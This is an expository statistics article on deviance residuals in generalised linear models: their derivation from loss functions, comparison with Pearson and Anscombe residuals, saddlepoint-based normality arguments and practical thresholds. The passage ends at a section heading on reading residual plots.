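# Deviance residuals as a check on whether a loss function fits the data

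## From a loss function to a deviance residual

A deviance residual measures how far an observed outcome lies from a statistical model's prediction, using the model's loss function. It has the same sign as the ordinary residual, which is the observed value minus the predicted one, but its size comes from the loss. Statisticians use it mainly with generalised linear models, which are regression models for counts, costs, waiting times and other outcomes that a normal distribution describes badly. Analysts plot the deviance residuals to check whether they look roughly like draws from a normal distribution, as they should when the loss suits the data.

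This section applies to any forecast of a number. For example, an insurer may want to predict the cost of a workplace injury claim from the worker's age, weekly pay and a first estimate of the cost. No formula can give the exact cost from these predictors. *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2020) divides the variation in such outcomes into a systematic component, which follows the predictors, and a random component, which covers everything else, including the effect of any predictor left out of the model. Together, these make up the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produces the outcomes, including how they scatter around their mean.

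To fit a model, an analyst picks a loss function, which is a penalty for forecasting one value when another occurs. A computer then searches for the model settings that minimize the total penalty over past data. Squared error, the familiar choice, gives a miss of 10 a penalty of 100 and a miss of 5 a penalty of 25. Choosing it also means making an assumption about the random component, whether or not the analyst realizes it.

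### Losses and the distributions behind them

Suppose each outcome y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Its density is then proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/2). The likelihood of a whole data set is the probability density that the model gives to all the observed outcomes together, which is the product of their individual densities. Its logarithm is a constant minus half the sum of squared errors, so minimising squared error is the same as fitting this normal distribution by maximum likelihood.

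The same step works for other losses. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries and data scientists, write the general condition as

density = exp(−loss + a(y)),

where a(y) may depend on the outcome but not on the prediction. Whenever a distribution of this form exists, minimising the loss and maximising the likelihood are one operation. Absolute error satisfies the condition with the Laplace distribution, whose density is ½ exp(−|y − μ|): a sharp peak at the centre, and tails that thin out more slowly than those of the normal.

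Most of the theory of deviance residuals concerns a group of distributions called the exponential dispersion family. The normal belongs to it, and so do the Poisson (for counts), the gamma and the inverse Gaussian (both for positive, right-skewed quantities). The Laplace does not. Dunn and Smyth (1996), in *Randomized Quantile Residuals*, write the density of a member as

f(y) = a(y, φ) exp{[yθ − κ(θ)]/φ}.

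Here θ is a parameter that stands in for the mean, and the function κ determines which member of the family this is. The mean is the first derivative, μ = κ′(θ). The variance is φ times the second derivative, κ″(θ), and when one rewrites that second derivative in terms of the mean it becomes the variance function V(μ). Hence

variance of y = φ V(μ).

The variance function V(μ) describes how scatter changes with the mean, and the dispersion φ is the constant that multiplies it. For the Poisson, κ(θ) = exp(θ), whose first and second derivatives both equal exp(θ), so V(μ) = μ. Since φ = 1, the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. For the gamma, V(μ) = μ², so a model with φ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 50 where the mean is 100, and of 500 where the mean is 1,000. The variance is a hundred times larger in the second case but φ is the same, which is why Goldburd and colleagues warn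 readers not to confuse φ with the variance.

In all four of these distributions, the variance function is a power of the mean, V(μ) = μ^p. The exponent p, called the Tweedie power, is 0 for the normal, 1 for the Poisson, 2 for the gamma, and 3 for the inverse Gaussian. *TweedieRegressor*, in the Python library scikit-learn, lets users choose the distribution by setting p, which defaults to 0, the normal. Powers between 1 and 2 give the distribution of a sum of a random number of gamma-distributed amounts, which suits outcomes that are often exactly zero and otherwise positive, such as the yearly claims on an insurance policy.

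No distribution in the family has a power between 0 and 1, so *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) covers only powers of 1 and above. The loss formula still makes sense for powers between 0 and 1, and Fissler and colleagues point out that it remains a legitimate score for forecasts of the mean. An analyst could fit a model with it and compute residuals, but the family has no distribution to compare those residuals with.

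### What "the loss matches the data" can mean

People use this phrase for three different claims, and a loss can satisfy a weaker one while failing a stronger.

The least demanding claim is that the loss has the right target. The constant forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the outcomes, and the one with the lowest expected absolute error is the median. In skewed data these are far apart. Fissler and colleagues split about 82,000 workers' compensation claims into a training set and a test set. In the training set the mean cost is 13,001, yet four claims in ten cost 461 or less. An insurer that charged every policyholder the median claim would go broke. Transforming the outcome can also lead to the wrong target. When they fitted the logarithm of the cost by squared error and converted the predictions back, they had to multiply every prediction by 6.64 to make the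 average prediction match the average cost. The correction was needed because the fit had estimated the mean of the logarithm, which differs from the logarithm of the mean.

Squared error, the Poisson loss, the gamma loss and infinitely many others all have the mean as their target, so getting the target right still leaves many losses to choose from. They differ in their variance function, V(μ). A second, stronger claim is therefore that the loss implies the right relation between the mean and the scatter. This relation affects the fit directly because the equations for the best coefficients divide each error by V(μ), so errors count for less where the loss implies wide scatter.

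A variance function can be right even when the distribution is plainly wrong. Nelder and Wedderburn give an example in *Generalized Linear Models* (1972), the paper that introduced this class of models. The statistician Ronald Fisher had published 16 measurements, in millimetres, of the response of cattle to tuberculin. He had reasons to think that their variance was proportional to their mean, as it is for Poisson counts, so he estimated the treatment effects as if they were Poisson counts, which they could not have been. Nelder and Wedderburn reanalysed the measurements by taking square roots and treating the results as normally distributed. Fisher's estimates for two of the treatments were 0.2089 and 0.2108, and theirs were 0.2092 and 0.2115. Jørgensen notes in a later overview, also titled *Generalized Linear Models*, that most estimates and tests for these models need only the mean and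 the variance to be right.

The strongest claim is that the loss implies the correct full distribution. Estimating the probability that an insurance claim will exceed 100,000 requires this, because the mean and variance do not determine the tail. For example, the gamma and the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal) can both have a standard deviation proportional to the mean, so both fit V(μ) = μ². But when the standard deviation equals the mean, the gamma has a skewness of 2 and the lognormal has a skewness of 4. A gamma loss applied to lognormal data would have the right target and variance function but would still understate the frequency of the very largest outcomes.

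Deviance residuals are used to check the variance function and the shape of the distribution. Whether the user of a forecast needs a mean or a median depends on what the forecast is for, so it cannot be determined from the residuals.

### Raw and Pearson residuals

Plotting the raw residuals, observed minus predicted, is a poor way to check the assumed scatter of claim costs, because the plot can look wrong even when the model is correct. If the true distribution is a gamma, the errors on claims with a predicted cost of 50,000 are spread a hundred times as widely as those on claims with a predicted cost of 500, so a plot of all the residuals shows a mass near zero and a few enormous values. The outcomes are also skewed at every level of the prediction, with many somewhat below the mean and a few far above it. An analyst who compared these residuals with a bell curve would reject a correct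 model. Dunn and Smyth write that outside normal regression the usual residuals can be so far from normality and equal variance that they are of no practical use.

Unequal spread has an easy remedy. The Pearson residual divides the error by the square root of the variance function:

Pearson residual = (y − μ)/√V(μ).

If the variance function is right, every Pearson residual has mean zero and variance φ whatever the prediction, ignoring uncertainty in the fitted means. For a gamma model, the Pearson residual is the relative error, (y − μ)/μ, so a claim 20% above its prediction has a residual of 0.2 whether the prediction was 500 or 50,000.

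Dividing does not remove the skewness, because the divisor at a given prediction is the same for every outcome, and dividing by a fixed number does not change the shape of a distribution. Jørgensen therefore recommends the deviance residual instead.

### The unit deviance and its square root

Turning a loss into a residual requires a zero point. Even at a perfect prediction, the negative log-likelihood of an observation takes a nonzero value that depends on the outcome and has no particular meaning. Statisticians set the zero at the loss of the saturated model, which has as many parameters as observations and predicts each of them exactly. Nelder and Wedderburn called it the complete model. It is useless for forecasting because it only copies the data, but no model can have a lower loss on those data.

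The unit deviance is twice the amount by which the loss at the actual prediction exceeds the loss at a perfect one. With t(y, μ) for the part of the log-likelihood that involves the mean, yθ − κ(θ), Dunn and Smyth write it as

d(y, μ) = 2{t(y, y) − t(y, μ)}.

It is zero when y = μ and positive otherwise. The dispersion has dropped out, because t leaves it aside. The deviance residual is the square root, with the sign of the error:

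deviance residual = sign(y − μ) √d(y, μ).

The factor of two makes the deviance residual equal the ordinary residual for the normal distribution. The normal loss is half the squared error, so doubling it gives d = (y − μ)², and taking the square root and restoring the sign gives y − μ. The Pearson residual is also y − μ here. The rest of the definition extends this case to other losses.

The density of any member of the family is a factor free of μ times exp{−d(y, μ)/(2φ)}, where d is the unit deviance. The log-likelihood of the data is therefore a constant minus the total deviance divided by 2φ, so maximising the likelihood minimises the total deviance. Machine-learning code uses the same identity. According to a comment in Debian's packaged copy of *glm.py*, the scikit-learn source file for these models, half the deviance is the negative log-likelihood up to a constant. Each squared deviance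 residual is therefore one observation's share of the total deviance that the fit minimised.

| Distribution | Tweedie power p | V(μ) | Unit deviance d(y, μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | (y − μ)² |
| Poisson | 1 | μ | 2[y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)] |
| Gamma | 2 | μ² | 2[(y − μ)/μ − ln(y/μ)] |
| Inverse Gaussian | 3 | μ³ | (y − μ)²/(μ²y) |

For a Poisson count of zero, the term y ln(y/μ) counts as zero and the unit deviance is 2μ. The gamma and inverse Gaussian formulas break down at zero, as they should, because neither distribution allows an outcome of zero. For other powers, apart from 1 and 2 themselves and the gap between 0 and 1, Fissler and colleagues give a single formula, which for positive outcomes reads

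d(y, μ) = 2[ y^(2−p)/((1−p)(2−p)) − yμ^(1−p)/(1−p) + μ^(2−p)/(2−p) ].

These expressions look unrelated, but Jørgensen derives them all from the variance function alone:

d(y, μ) = 2 ∫ (y − z)/V(z) dz, with z running from μ to y.

With V(z) = z, for instance, the integral is y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ), and doubling it gives the Poisson row of the table. Holding the variance function fixed at V(μ) makes the integral (y − μ)²/(2V(μ)), and doubling that gives the square of the Pearson residual. The deviance instead lets V change between the prediction and the outcome. Where scatter grows with the mean, V increases between the prediction and a high outcome, so the deviance residual is smaller than the Pearson residual. For a low outcome, V decreases and the deviance residual is larger in size. This shortens the long right tail and lengthens the cramped left side, which makes a skewed distribution look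 more symmetric.

### One prediction and two outcomes

For a prediction of 10, an outcome of 20 is double the prediction and an outcome of 5 is half of it. The last column of the table below gives the outcome less than 10 whose deviance residual is the same size as that of 20.

| Assumed distribution | Residual at 20 | Residual at 5 | Ratio of sizes | Low outcome as extreme as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
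| Normal | 10 | −5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Poisson | 2.78 | −1.75 | 1.59 | 2.6 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | −0.62 | 1.26 | 4.1 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.224 | −0.224 | 1.00 | 5 |

Under the normal distribution, the deviance residual for an outcome at twice the predicted mean is twice as large as for one at half the mean, because only the distance from the mean counts. Under the inverse Gaussian, the two residuals are equal in size. The Poisson and the gamma fall in between. With a predicted mean of 10, the Pearson residuals for the same two outcomes are 3.16 and −1.58 under the Poisson, 1 and −0.5 under the gamma, and 0.316 and −0.158 under the inverse Gaussian, so the first is twice the size of the second in each case.

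The ratio and the last column show how much skewness each loss implies. For the residuals to be symmetric around zero, outcomes with residuals of equal size and opposite sign should be about equally far out in their tails. An analyst who chooses squared error assumes that, at a prediction of 10, an outcome of 20 is as far out as an outcome of 0. With the gamma loss, an outcome of 20 is as far out as one of about 4. If the real outcomes are more skewed than the loss implies, the large positive residuals stay too large, and if the outcomes are less skewed, the formula overcorrects and the left tail of the residuals is too long.

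Residuals in different rows of the table can't be compared by size because they have different units. A normal residual of 10 does not indicate a worse fit than a gamma residual of 0.78. If the outcome is an amount of money, the normal residual is in dollars, the Poisson residual is in square roots of dollars, and the gamma residual has no unit. Until the residuals are scaled by the dispersion, only the ratios between residuals in the same row can be compared across rows.

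### The recipe for other losses

A deviance residual can be calculated from any loss that is smallest when the prediction equals the outcome, even if the loss does not come from the exponential dispersion family. The residual is the square root of twice the amount by which the loss at the actual prediction exceeds the loss at a perfect prediction, with the sign of observed minus predicted.

The Poisson loss in most software, for example, is μ − y ln μ, which omits the terms that depend only on the outcome. For a prediction of 10 and an outcome of 20, the loss is 10 − 20 ln 10 = −36.05. For a perfect prediction of 20, it is 20 − 20 ln 20 = −39.91. The excess is 3.86, twice the excess is 7.73, and the square root is 2.78, as in the table. The negative losses don't matter, because the subtraction removes any constant the software omits. If a program minimises the squared error without the factor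 of one half, every residual is too large by a factor of √2, which changes the scale of their distribution but not its shape.

*Construction and Extension of Dispersion Models* (2020) formalizes the recipe by defining a unit deviance as any function that is zero at y = μ and positive elsewhere, and builds wider classes of distributions from such functions. The residuals that the recipe produces are not necessarily close to normal. For absolute error, the residual is the square root of 2|y − μ| with the sign of y − μ, and these residuals are not close to normal even when the data follow a Laplace distribution.

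The condition on the loss excludes some cases. If an analyst assumes a lognormal distribution and writes its likelihood in terms of the mean of y, the loss is smallest at a prediction somewhat larger than y, because the mean of a lognormal lies above its median. Subtracting the loss at μ = y would then give a negative "excess" for some predictions, and a negative number has no real square root. Taking logarithms first and using the normal loss on the log scale avoids this problem.

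### Dispersion and leverage

Interpreting a raw deviance residual requires a threshold. Rodríguez, writing about logistic regression, suggests that a deviance residual above two may point to lack of fit. This threshold makes sense for logistic regression because the dispersion φ of binomial data, like that of Poisson counts, is known in advance. For continuous outcomes, φ is unknown, so one estimates it and divides each residual by the square root of the estimate.

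Suppose the outcomes at a prediction of 10 have a standard deviation of 4, and so a variance of 16. Since the variance is φV(μ), the dispersion φ is 16 for the normal, 1.6 for the Poisson, 0.16 for the gamma and 0.016 for the inverse Gaussian. (A Poisson dispersion above 1 means that the counts vary more than a true Poisson allows, a common condition called overdispersion.) Dividing the residuals by √φ makes them comparable across losses. For outcomes of 20 and 5, the scaled residuals are 2.50 and −1.25 under the normal, 2.20 and −1.38 under the Poisson, 1.96 and −1.55 under the gamma, and 1.77 and −1.77 under the inverse Gaussian. An outcome of 20 therefore counts as 2.5 standard deviations above the prediction under the normal, but less than 2 under the gamma or inverse Gaussian.

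Jørgensen estimates φ by dividing the sum of the squared Pearson residuals by n − k, where n is the number of observations and k is the number of fitted coefficients. He advises against using the deviance residuals instead, although some programs do so by dividing the total deviance by n − k. The deviance-based estimate is biased when the variance function is not constant, and more data does not remove the bias. With positive outcomes, rounding errors in very small values can also distort it.

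The other adjustment deals with the fact that the model has already seen the data. A fitted curve passes closer to the observations that determined it than the true curve would, so residuals on the training data are a little too small. The shrinkage is uneven. In a straight-line fit, a point far out to one side has a strong effect on the slope and ends up close to the line almost regardless of its value. The leverage h of an observation measures this effect, from 0 for an observation with no influence on its own prediction to 1 for an observation that the model is forced to match. In matrix terms it is the corresponding diagonal entry of

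H = W^½ X (XᵀWX)⁻¹ Xᵀ W^½,

where X holds the predictors, one row for each observation, and W is a diagonal matrix of weights that depend on the variance function and on the link function, the transformation that connects the mean to the predictors. The variance of a residual is then approximately φ(1 − h) in place of φ. SAS's *The GENMOD Procedure*, the manual for a commercial statistics package, gives the standardised form:

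standardised deviance residual = sign(y − μ) √d(y, μ) / √(φ(1 − h)).

The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so their average is k/n. With 5 coefficients and 1,000 observations, the average correction is a quarter of one per cent, small enough to ignore except at isolated points. With 5 coefficients and 20 observations, the average leverage is 0.25 and a typical residual grows by about 15%, enough to visibly change a plot.

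### Where the method came from

Nelder and Wedderburn proposed the word "deviance" in 1972 and listed its formulas for the normal, Poisson, binomial and gamma distributions. They used its total over all observations to judge whether adding terms to a model was worth the extra complexity. Later work examined individual observations. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) used quantities the fitting program had already computed to build measures for detecting outlying responses and extreme predictor values. According to Dunn and Smyth, Pierce and Schafer gave theoretical grounds in 1986 for expecting deviance residuals to be closer to normal than Pearson residuals are.

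For years, the statistical language R by default printed a summary of the deviance residuals at the top of its output for every generalised linear model. R stopped doing this in version 4.3.0, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Deviance Residuals*, and users now have to request the residuals.

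## Why a correct loss gives roughly normal residuals

Suppose the outcomes really do come from the distribution behind the loss, and the predictions equal the true means. Let z be the scaled residual, which is the deviance residual divided by √φ. If the outcomes do not scatter too widely relative to their mean, z behaves roughly like a draw from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Part of the reason is already visible in the density of the exponential dispersion family:

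f(y) = b(y, φ) exp{−d(y, μ)/(2φ)}.

Since d/φ = z², the exponential equals exp(−z²/2), as in the standard normal density. The density of z could still differ from the normal because of the factor b(y, φ) and the stretching caused by changing variables from y to z.

### The saddlepoint approximation

For most members of the family, b(y, φ) has no simple formula. It does not depend on μ, however, so one can work out its value using whatever mean is convenient, and the convenient choice is μ = y. The unit deviance is then zero and the exponential equals 1, so b(y, φ) is the height of a density at its own mean, for the member of the family whose mean is y. That distribution has variance φV(y). If it is close to normal, its height at the mean is close to 1/√(2πφV(y)), the height of a normal density with the same variance. Putting this in place of b gives the saddlepoint approximation:

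f(y) ≈ (2πφV(y))^(−1/2) exp{−d(y, μ)/(2φ)}.

A distribution with a small φ is close to normal for the same reason that averages are. If k independent outcomes have the same mean and dispersion φ, their average belongs to the same family and has the same mean, but its dispersion is φ/k. For example, a gamma outcome with φ = 0.1 is distributed like the average of ten exponential waiting times, since the exponential is the gamma with φ = 1. Smyth notes in *Pearson's Goodness of Fit Statistic as a Score Test Statistic* that any exponential dispersion model tends to normality as φ goes to zero.

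The saddlepoint approximation works better than using the central limit theorem to approximate the whole density by a single normal curve, as Dunn and Smyth (2018) explain in their textbook *Generalized Linear Models With Examples in R*. The single curve's error shrinks only like √φ, and the curve fits well near the mean but quickly gets worse in the tails. The saddlepoint approximation's error shrinks like φ and is relative, so a density of one in a million is off by about the same percentage as a density of one half. It has this advantage because it uses the normal distribution only for the height at the centre, where skewness does the least harm.

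The approximation is exact for the normal and inverse Gaussian distributions. For the gamma distribution, it replaces the gamma function in the density with Stirling's formula, a standard approximation to factorials, and the percentage error is the same at every outcome. The approximation overstates the density by about 8% when φ = 1, by 3% when φ = 1/3 and by less than 1% when φ = 0.1. For Poisson counts, the error is below 3% at counts of 3 or more, according to the textbook. The formula fails at a count of zero because V(0) = 0, but replacing V(y) with V(y + 1/6) fixes this and keeps the error within 2.3% at every count.

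### From outcomes to residuals

The density of z is the density of y divided by the rate dz/dy at which z changes with y. To find this rate, start from the integral formula for the unit deviance, d = 2 ∫ (y − t)/V(t) dt, with t running from μ to y. Its derivative with respect to y is 2I, where

I = ∫ dt/V(t), with t running from μ to y.

Differentiating both sides of z² = d/φ gives 2z dz/dy = 2I/φ, so dz/dy = I/(φz). Dividing the saddlepoint density by this rate, and writing r = z√φ for the unscaled deviance residual, gives

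density of z ≈ [exp(−z²/2)/√(2π)] × c, where c = r/(I √V(y)).

The part in square brackets is the standard normal density, and c is a correction factor. The dispersion φ has cancelled out of c, which depends only on the outcome and the prediction. When the outcome is very close to the prediction, r is approximately (y − μ)/√V(μ) and I is approximately (y − μ)/V(μ), so c is approximately 1. For the gamma with a prediction of 10, c is 0.97 at an outcome of 11 and 1.04 at 9, compared with 0.78 at 20 and 1.24 at 5. When φ is small, outcomes as far out as 5 or 20 are rare, so c is close to 1 for nearly all the outcomes that occur, and a correct loss gives roughly normal residuals.

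For most losses φ has units, so whether it counts as small depends on the scale of the data. Recording costs in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides the normal dispersion by a million without making the data any less variable. The relevant measure is the scatter relative to the mean, given by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For Tweedie power p, its square is φμ^(p−2). Dunn and Smyth, in *Tweedie Family Densities*, show that for a given p the accuracy of the saddlepoint approximation depends on the outcome and the dispersion only through φy^(p−2), which is the same quantity with the outcome in place of the mean. For the gamma this is φ. For the Poisson it is φ/y, so the approximation improves as the counts grow. For the inverse Gaussian, the relative scatter grows with the mean.

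### The leftover shift

When outcomes are right-skewed, the deviance residuals of a correct model are centred slightly below zero. More than half of the outcomes lie below the mean, and each residual has the same sign as y − μ, so more than half of the residuals are negative. If the residuals are also close to symmetric, their centre must be below zero.

An expansion of the correction factor shows by how much. Let e = y − μ and a = V′(μ)/V(μ), the proportional rate at which the variance function rises at the prediction. For outcomes near the prediction,

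r ≈ (e/√V(μ)) (1 − ae/6) and c ≈ 1 − ae/6.

Within the exponential dispersion family, the skewness of the outcome (its average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations) is γ = √φ V′(μ)/√V(μ). Since e is approximately z√(φV(μ)), the correction factor becomes c ≈ 1 − γz/6. To this order, multiplying a standard normal density by 1 − γz/6 is the same as shifting it left by γ/6. The scaled deviance residual is therefore approximately normal with mean −γ/6 and variance 1.

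The adjusted deviance residual, which Pierce and Schafer proposed in their 1986 paper, adds this amount back:

adjusted residual = z + γ/6.

With a Tweedie variance function, γ is p times the coefficient of variation. If the prediction is 10 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, the coefficient of variation is 0.4, so the adjustment is 0.07 for the Poisson, 0.13 for the gamma and 0.20 for the inverse Gaussian. In a gamma model, the adjustment is √φ/3 for every observation, so the unadjusted residuals are all shifted slightly downwards. In an inverse Gaussian model, it grows with the square root of the prediction, so with the same dispersion it rises from 0.20 at a prediction of 10 to 0.40 at a prediction of 40. The unadjusted residuals therefore drift downwards as the predictions rise, even when the model is correct.

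Fitting the model does not remove the shift. The equations for the coefficients set weighted sums of the raw errors to zero, with weights that depend on the variance function, but they do not constrain the average deviance residual. In *Adjusted quantile residual for generalized linear models*, Scudilio and Pereira (2017) simulated gamma and inverse Gaussian regressions with 15 and 50 observations. They report that the standardised deviance residual has a negative mean, especially when the outcome is highly variable, and that the standardised Pearson residual is skewed.

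Estimating the means also changes the distribution slightly. According to *The distribution of Pearson residuals in generalized linear models* (Cordeiro and Simas, 2008), residuals from fitted means generally differ in distribution from residuals at the true means by terms of order 1/n, where n is the number of observations. This difference shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the shift of γ/6 does not.

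### How fast the residuals become normal

Dunn and Smyth (1996) state that the Pearson and deviance residuals both converge to normality as φ shrinks relative to the mean. They give an error of order √φ for the Pearson residual, from the central limit theorem, and of order φ for the deviance residual, from the saddlepoint approximation. Dividing φ by four should then halve the first error and quarter the second.

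The rate for the deviance residual needs a qualification, because the shift γ/6 is itself of order √φ. The same paper acknowledges that deviance residuals do not generally have mean zero, even at the true means. The faster rate holds for the squared residual, and for the signed residual once the shift is taken out. In the squared residual, z and −z count together, so the terms −γz/6 and +γz/6 cancel. Exact values for the gamma distribution show both rates:

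| Dispersion φ | Skewness of the Pearson residual | Share of residuals below zero | Mean of z² (1 if z is standard normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.632 | 1.154 |
| 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.567 | 1.041 |
| 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 1.010 |

From each row to the next, the skewness of the Pearson residual halves, and so does the amount by which the fraction of negative residuals exceeds one half. The error in the mean of z² falls to about a quarter of its previous value.

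Both residuals have an error of order √φ, but the errors differ in form. For the scaled Pearson residual x, the standard expansion multiplies the normal density by 1 + γ(x³ − 3x)/6. The cubic term makes one tail longer than the other, which shifting the residuals cannot correct. The deviance residual has only the linear term, so its distribution is nearly normal in shape but slightly shifted. A shift keeps a straight line straight on a Q–Q plot, which compares sorted residuals with normal quantiles, so the deviance residual suits a check of shape even without the adjustment for this shift.

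### A test on exponential data

The exponential distribution is a severe test because its standard deviation equals its mean and its skewness is 2. If the true mean is known, the scaled residual is the gamma deviance residual, since φ = 1, and its exact distribution follows from the exponential one. For example, z = 1 when the outcome is 2.358 times the mean, so the probability that z is at most 1 is 1 − exp(−2.358) = 0.905. The theory predicts a normal distribution with mean −2/6 = −1/3.

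| Value | Deviance residual at most this value (exact) | Normal with mean −1/3 | Standard normal | Pearson residual at most this value (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.841 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.950 |

The shifted normal is off by at most 0.008 at these five points, even though the exponential density peaks at zero and looks nothing like a bell curve. The standard normal is off by 0.13 at zero. The actual mean of the residuals is about −0.34, and their standard deviation is about 1.02.

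Even when the loss is exactly right, 5.1% of the deviance residuals lie below −2 and only 1.1% lie above 2, compared with 2.3% on each side for a standard normal. An analyst who ignored the shift could easily conclude that the loss overcorrects for skewness. The Pearson residual has the correct mean and variance, but it can never fall below −1, and 5% of its values lie above 2.

### The inverse Gaussian

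When the outcome is inverse Gaussian, the squared deviance residual has exactly the distribution of a squared mean-zero normal variable, but the residual itself is not exactly normal. Dunn and Smyth write that it is, and their 2018 textbook repeats the statement.

The saddlepoint density is exact here, so the formula for the density of z is exact too. With V(t) = t³, the integral I is (y² − μ²)/(2μ²y²), and the correction factor simplifies to

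c = 2μ/(μ + y).

This factor equals 1 only at y = μ, whereas an exactly normal z would require it to equal 1 for every outcome. For a prediction of 10, the factor is 2/3 at an outcome of 20 and 4/3 at an outcome of 5. These two outcomes give residuals of equal size and opposite sign, so the negative residual has twice the density of the positive one.

Under the inverse Gaussian, the outcomes y and μ²/y have residuals of equal size and opposite sign. Their correction factors to the normal density are 2μ/(μ + y) and 2y/(μ + y), which add up to exactly 2, as two factors of 1 would. The excess of small outcomes therefore makes up for the shortage of large ones at every size of residual. As a result, the squared residual z² follows exactly the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The residual z itself is not exactly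 standard normal, because negative residuals are more likely than positive ones of the same size.

The imbalance between negative and positive residuals depends on the relative scatter. The shape parameter of the inverse Gaussian is 1/φ. When it equals the mean, the coefficient of variation is 1 and the residual is negative with probability 0.668. About 4.0% of residuals then lie below −2 and 0.5% above 2. The total is 4.55%, the same as for a standard normal, so a rule that flags residuals by size alone has the right false-alarm rate, but nearly all of its false alarms are for unusually small outcomes. When the shape parameter is ten times the mean, the probability of a negative residual falls to 0.562.

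### Anscombe's transformation

An older approach to normal residuals transforms the outcome directly. In 1953 the statistician Frank Anscombe proposed replacing y by a function A(y) chosen to make its distribution as normal as possible. SAS Institute's *Anscombe Residuals* (1999), a page of software documentation, gives the function as

A(y) = ∫ V(t)^(−1/3) dt,

and defines the residual as (A(y) − A(μ))/(A′(μ)√V(μ)). The denominator is approximately the standard deviation of A(y), apart from the dispersion.

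For a Tweedie variance function, the integral is proportional to y^(1−p/3). The transformation is therefore the outcome itself for the normal, the power 2/3 for the Poisson, the cube root for the gamma and, as the limiting case when the exponent reaches zero, the logarithm for the inverse Gaussian. The gamma residual, for instance, is 3[(y/μ)^(1/3) − 1]. At a prediction of 10, the two kinds of residual nearly coincide:

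| Distribution | Transformation | Anscombe residual at 20 | Deviance residual at 20 | Anscombe residual at 5 | Deviance residual at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | y^(2/3) | 2.79 | 2.78 | −1.76 | −1.75 |
| Gamma | y^(1/3) | 0.780 | 0.783 | −0.619 | −0.622 |
| Inverse Gaussian | ln y | 0.219 | 0.224 | −0.219 | −0.224 |

Expanding the Anscombe residual around the prediction gives (e/√V(μ))(1 − ae/6), the same expression as for the deviance residual, so the two can differ only in higher-order terms. A deviance residual from a gamma model is therefore approximately the cube root of the outcome minus the cube root of the prediction, rescaled. Taking the cube root of an exponential outcome reduces its skewness from 2 to 0.17.

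The familiar advice to take logarithms of such data is meant to make the variance constant. For that purpose, one integrates V(t)^(−1/2) instead, which gives the square root for the Poisson and the logarithm for the gamma. The logarithm overcorrects skewness, so the log of an exponential outcome has a skewness of −1.14. In general, no single power of the outcome both brings it closest to normal and stabilises its variance. For example, Dunn and Smyth estimated p = 3.59 for the survival times of 48 animals given different poisons and treatments, in an experiment that Box and Cox had analysed in 1964. For this p, the power that brings the outcome closest to normal is about −0.2, while the power that stabilises its variance is about −0.8.

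The deviance residual has both roughly constant variance and a roughly normal shape, so there is no need to choose between them. It applies the curvature of y^(1−p/3) around each predicted mean and divides by the standard deviation that the loss implies there, so its scale changes with the prediction.

### Rules of thumb

The textbook by Dunn and Smyth turns the theory into thresholds, using a guideline from earlier work by Smyth and Verbyla. For each observation, one computes

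τ = φV(y)/(y − boundary)²,

where the boundary is the nearest limit of the possible outcomes, such as zero for a cost. For positive outcomes and a Tweedie variance function this is again φy^(p−2), the squared relative scatter. The guideline treats the saddlepoint approximation as adequate when τ is at most 1/3 for every observation. Pearson residuals rely on the central limit theorem, which converges more slowly, so for them the textbook lowers the limit to 1/5.

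| Distribution | Deviance residuals roughly normal if | Pearson residuals roughly normal if |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | φ ≤ 1/3 | φ ≤ 1/5 |
| Poisson | every count is at least 3 | every count is at least 5 |
| Binomial | at least 3 successes and 3 failures in every group | at least 5 successes and 5 failures in every group |

The gamma condition allows a standard deviation of up to 58% of the mean. If z² is chi-squared, the expected unit deviance should equal φ. According to the textbook, it is within about 5% of φ when φ is below 1/3. For the Poisson, the corresponding error is well below 10% once the mean exceeds 3. Small counts also cause a problem because they can take only a few values.

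Meeting these thresholds does not guarantee that the shift is negligible. In a gamma model at the limit, φ = 1/3, the scaled residuals have a mean of about −0.19 and 58% of them are negative. For the shape alone, however, the gamma threshold is stricter than necessary. The exponential has τ = 1, three times the limit, and its residuals still follow the shifted normal closely. According to the textbook, the chi-squared approximation may be good enough for practical use even when some observations fail the criterion.

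None of the conditions involves the sample size, because the distribution of each residual depends on the distribution of a single outcome, which does not change as more outcomes are collected. Residuals from a million exponential waiting times have the same shift as residuals from a hundred, but the shift is easier to detect in the larger sample.

### Which conclusions the residuals support

The derivation assumes that the loss matches the distribution of the outcomes, the predictions equal the true means, and the relative scatter is small. Under these assumptions, the residuals are close to normal. If the residuals are clearly not normal, at least one assumption is false, but not necessarily the one about the loss. The model may omit a predictor or a curve in the systematic component, or the scatter may be too large for the approximation.

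A wrong loss can also give roughly normal residuals. When the scatter is small enough, the correction factor is close to 1 for every variance function, so all the losses produce nearly the same residuals. For example, if outcomes have a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, an outcome 10% above its prediction has a scaled residual of 2.00 under the normal, 1.97 under the Poisson, 1.94 under the gamma and 1.91 under the inverse Gaussian. If the residuals at a given prediction look normal under one of these losses, they will look normal under the other three. Only the change in scatter from small predictions to large ones can then distinguish the losses.

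When the standard deviation is 40% of the mean, as in the earlier example of scaled residuals, the shape of the residuals differs much more from one loss to another, which helps distinguish the losses. But the greater scatter also makes the residuals from the correct loss less close to normal. Even with this much scatter, a normal shape doesn't prove that the loss is correct, since a wrong loss can produce residuals that look normal.

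## Reading the residual plots, and how they can favour the wrong loss

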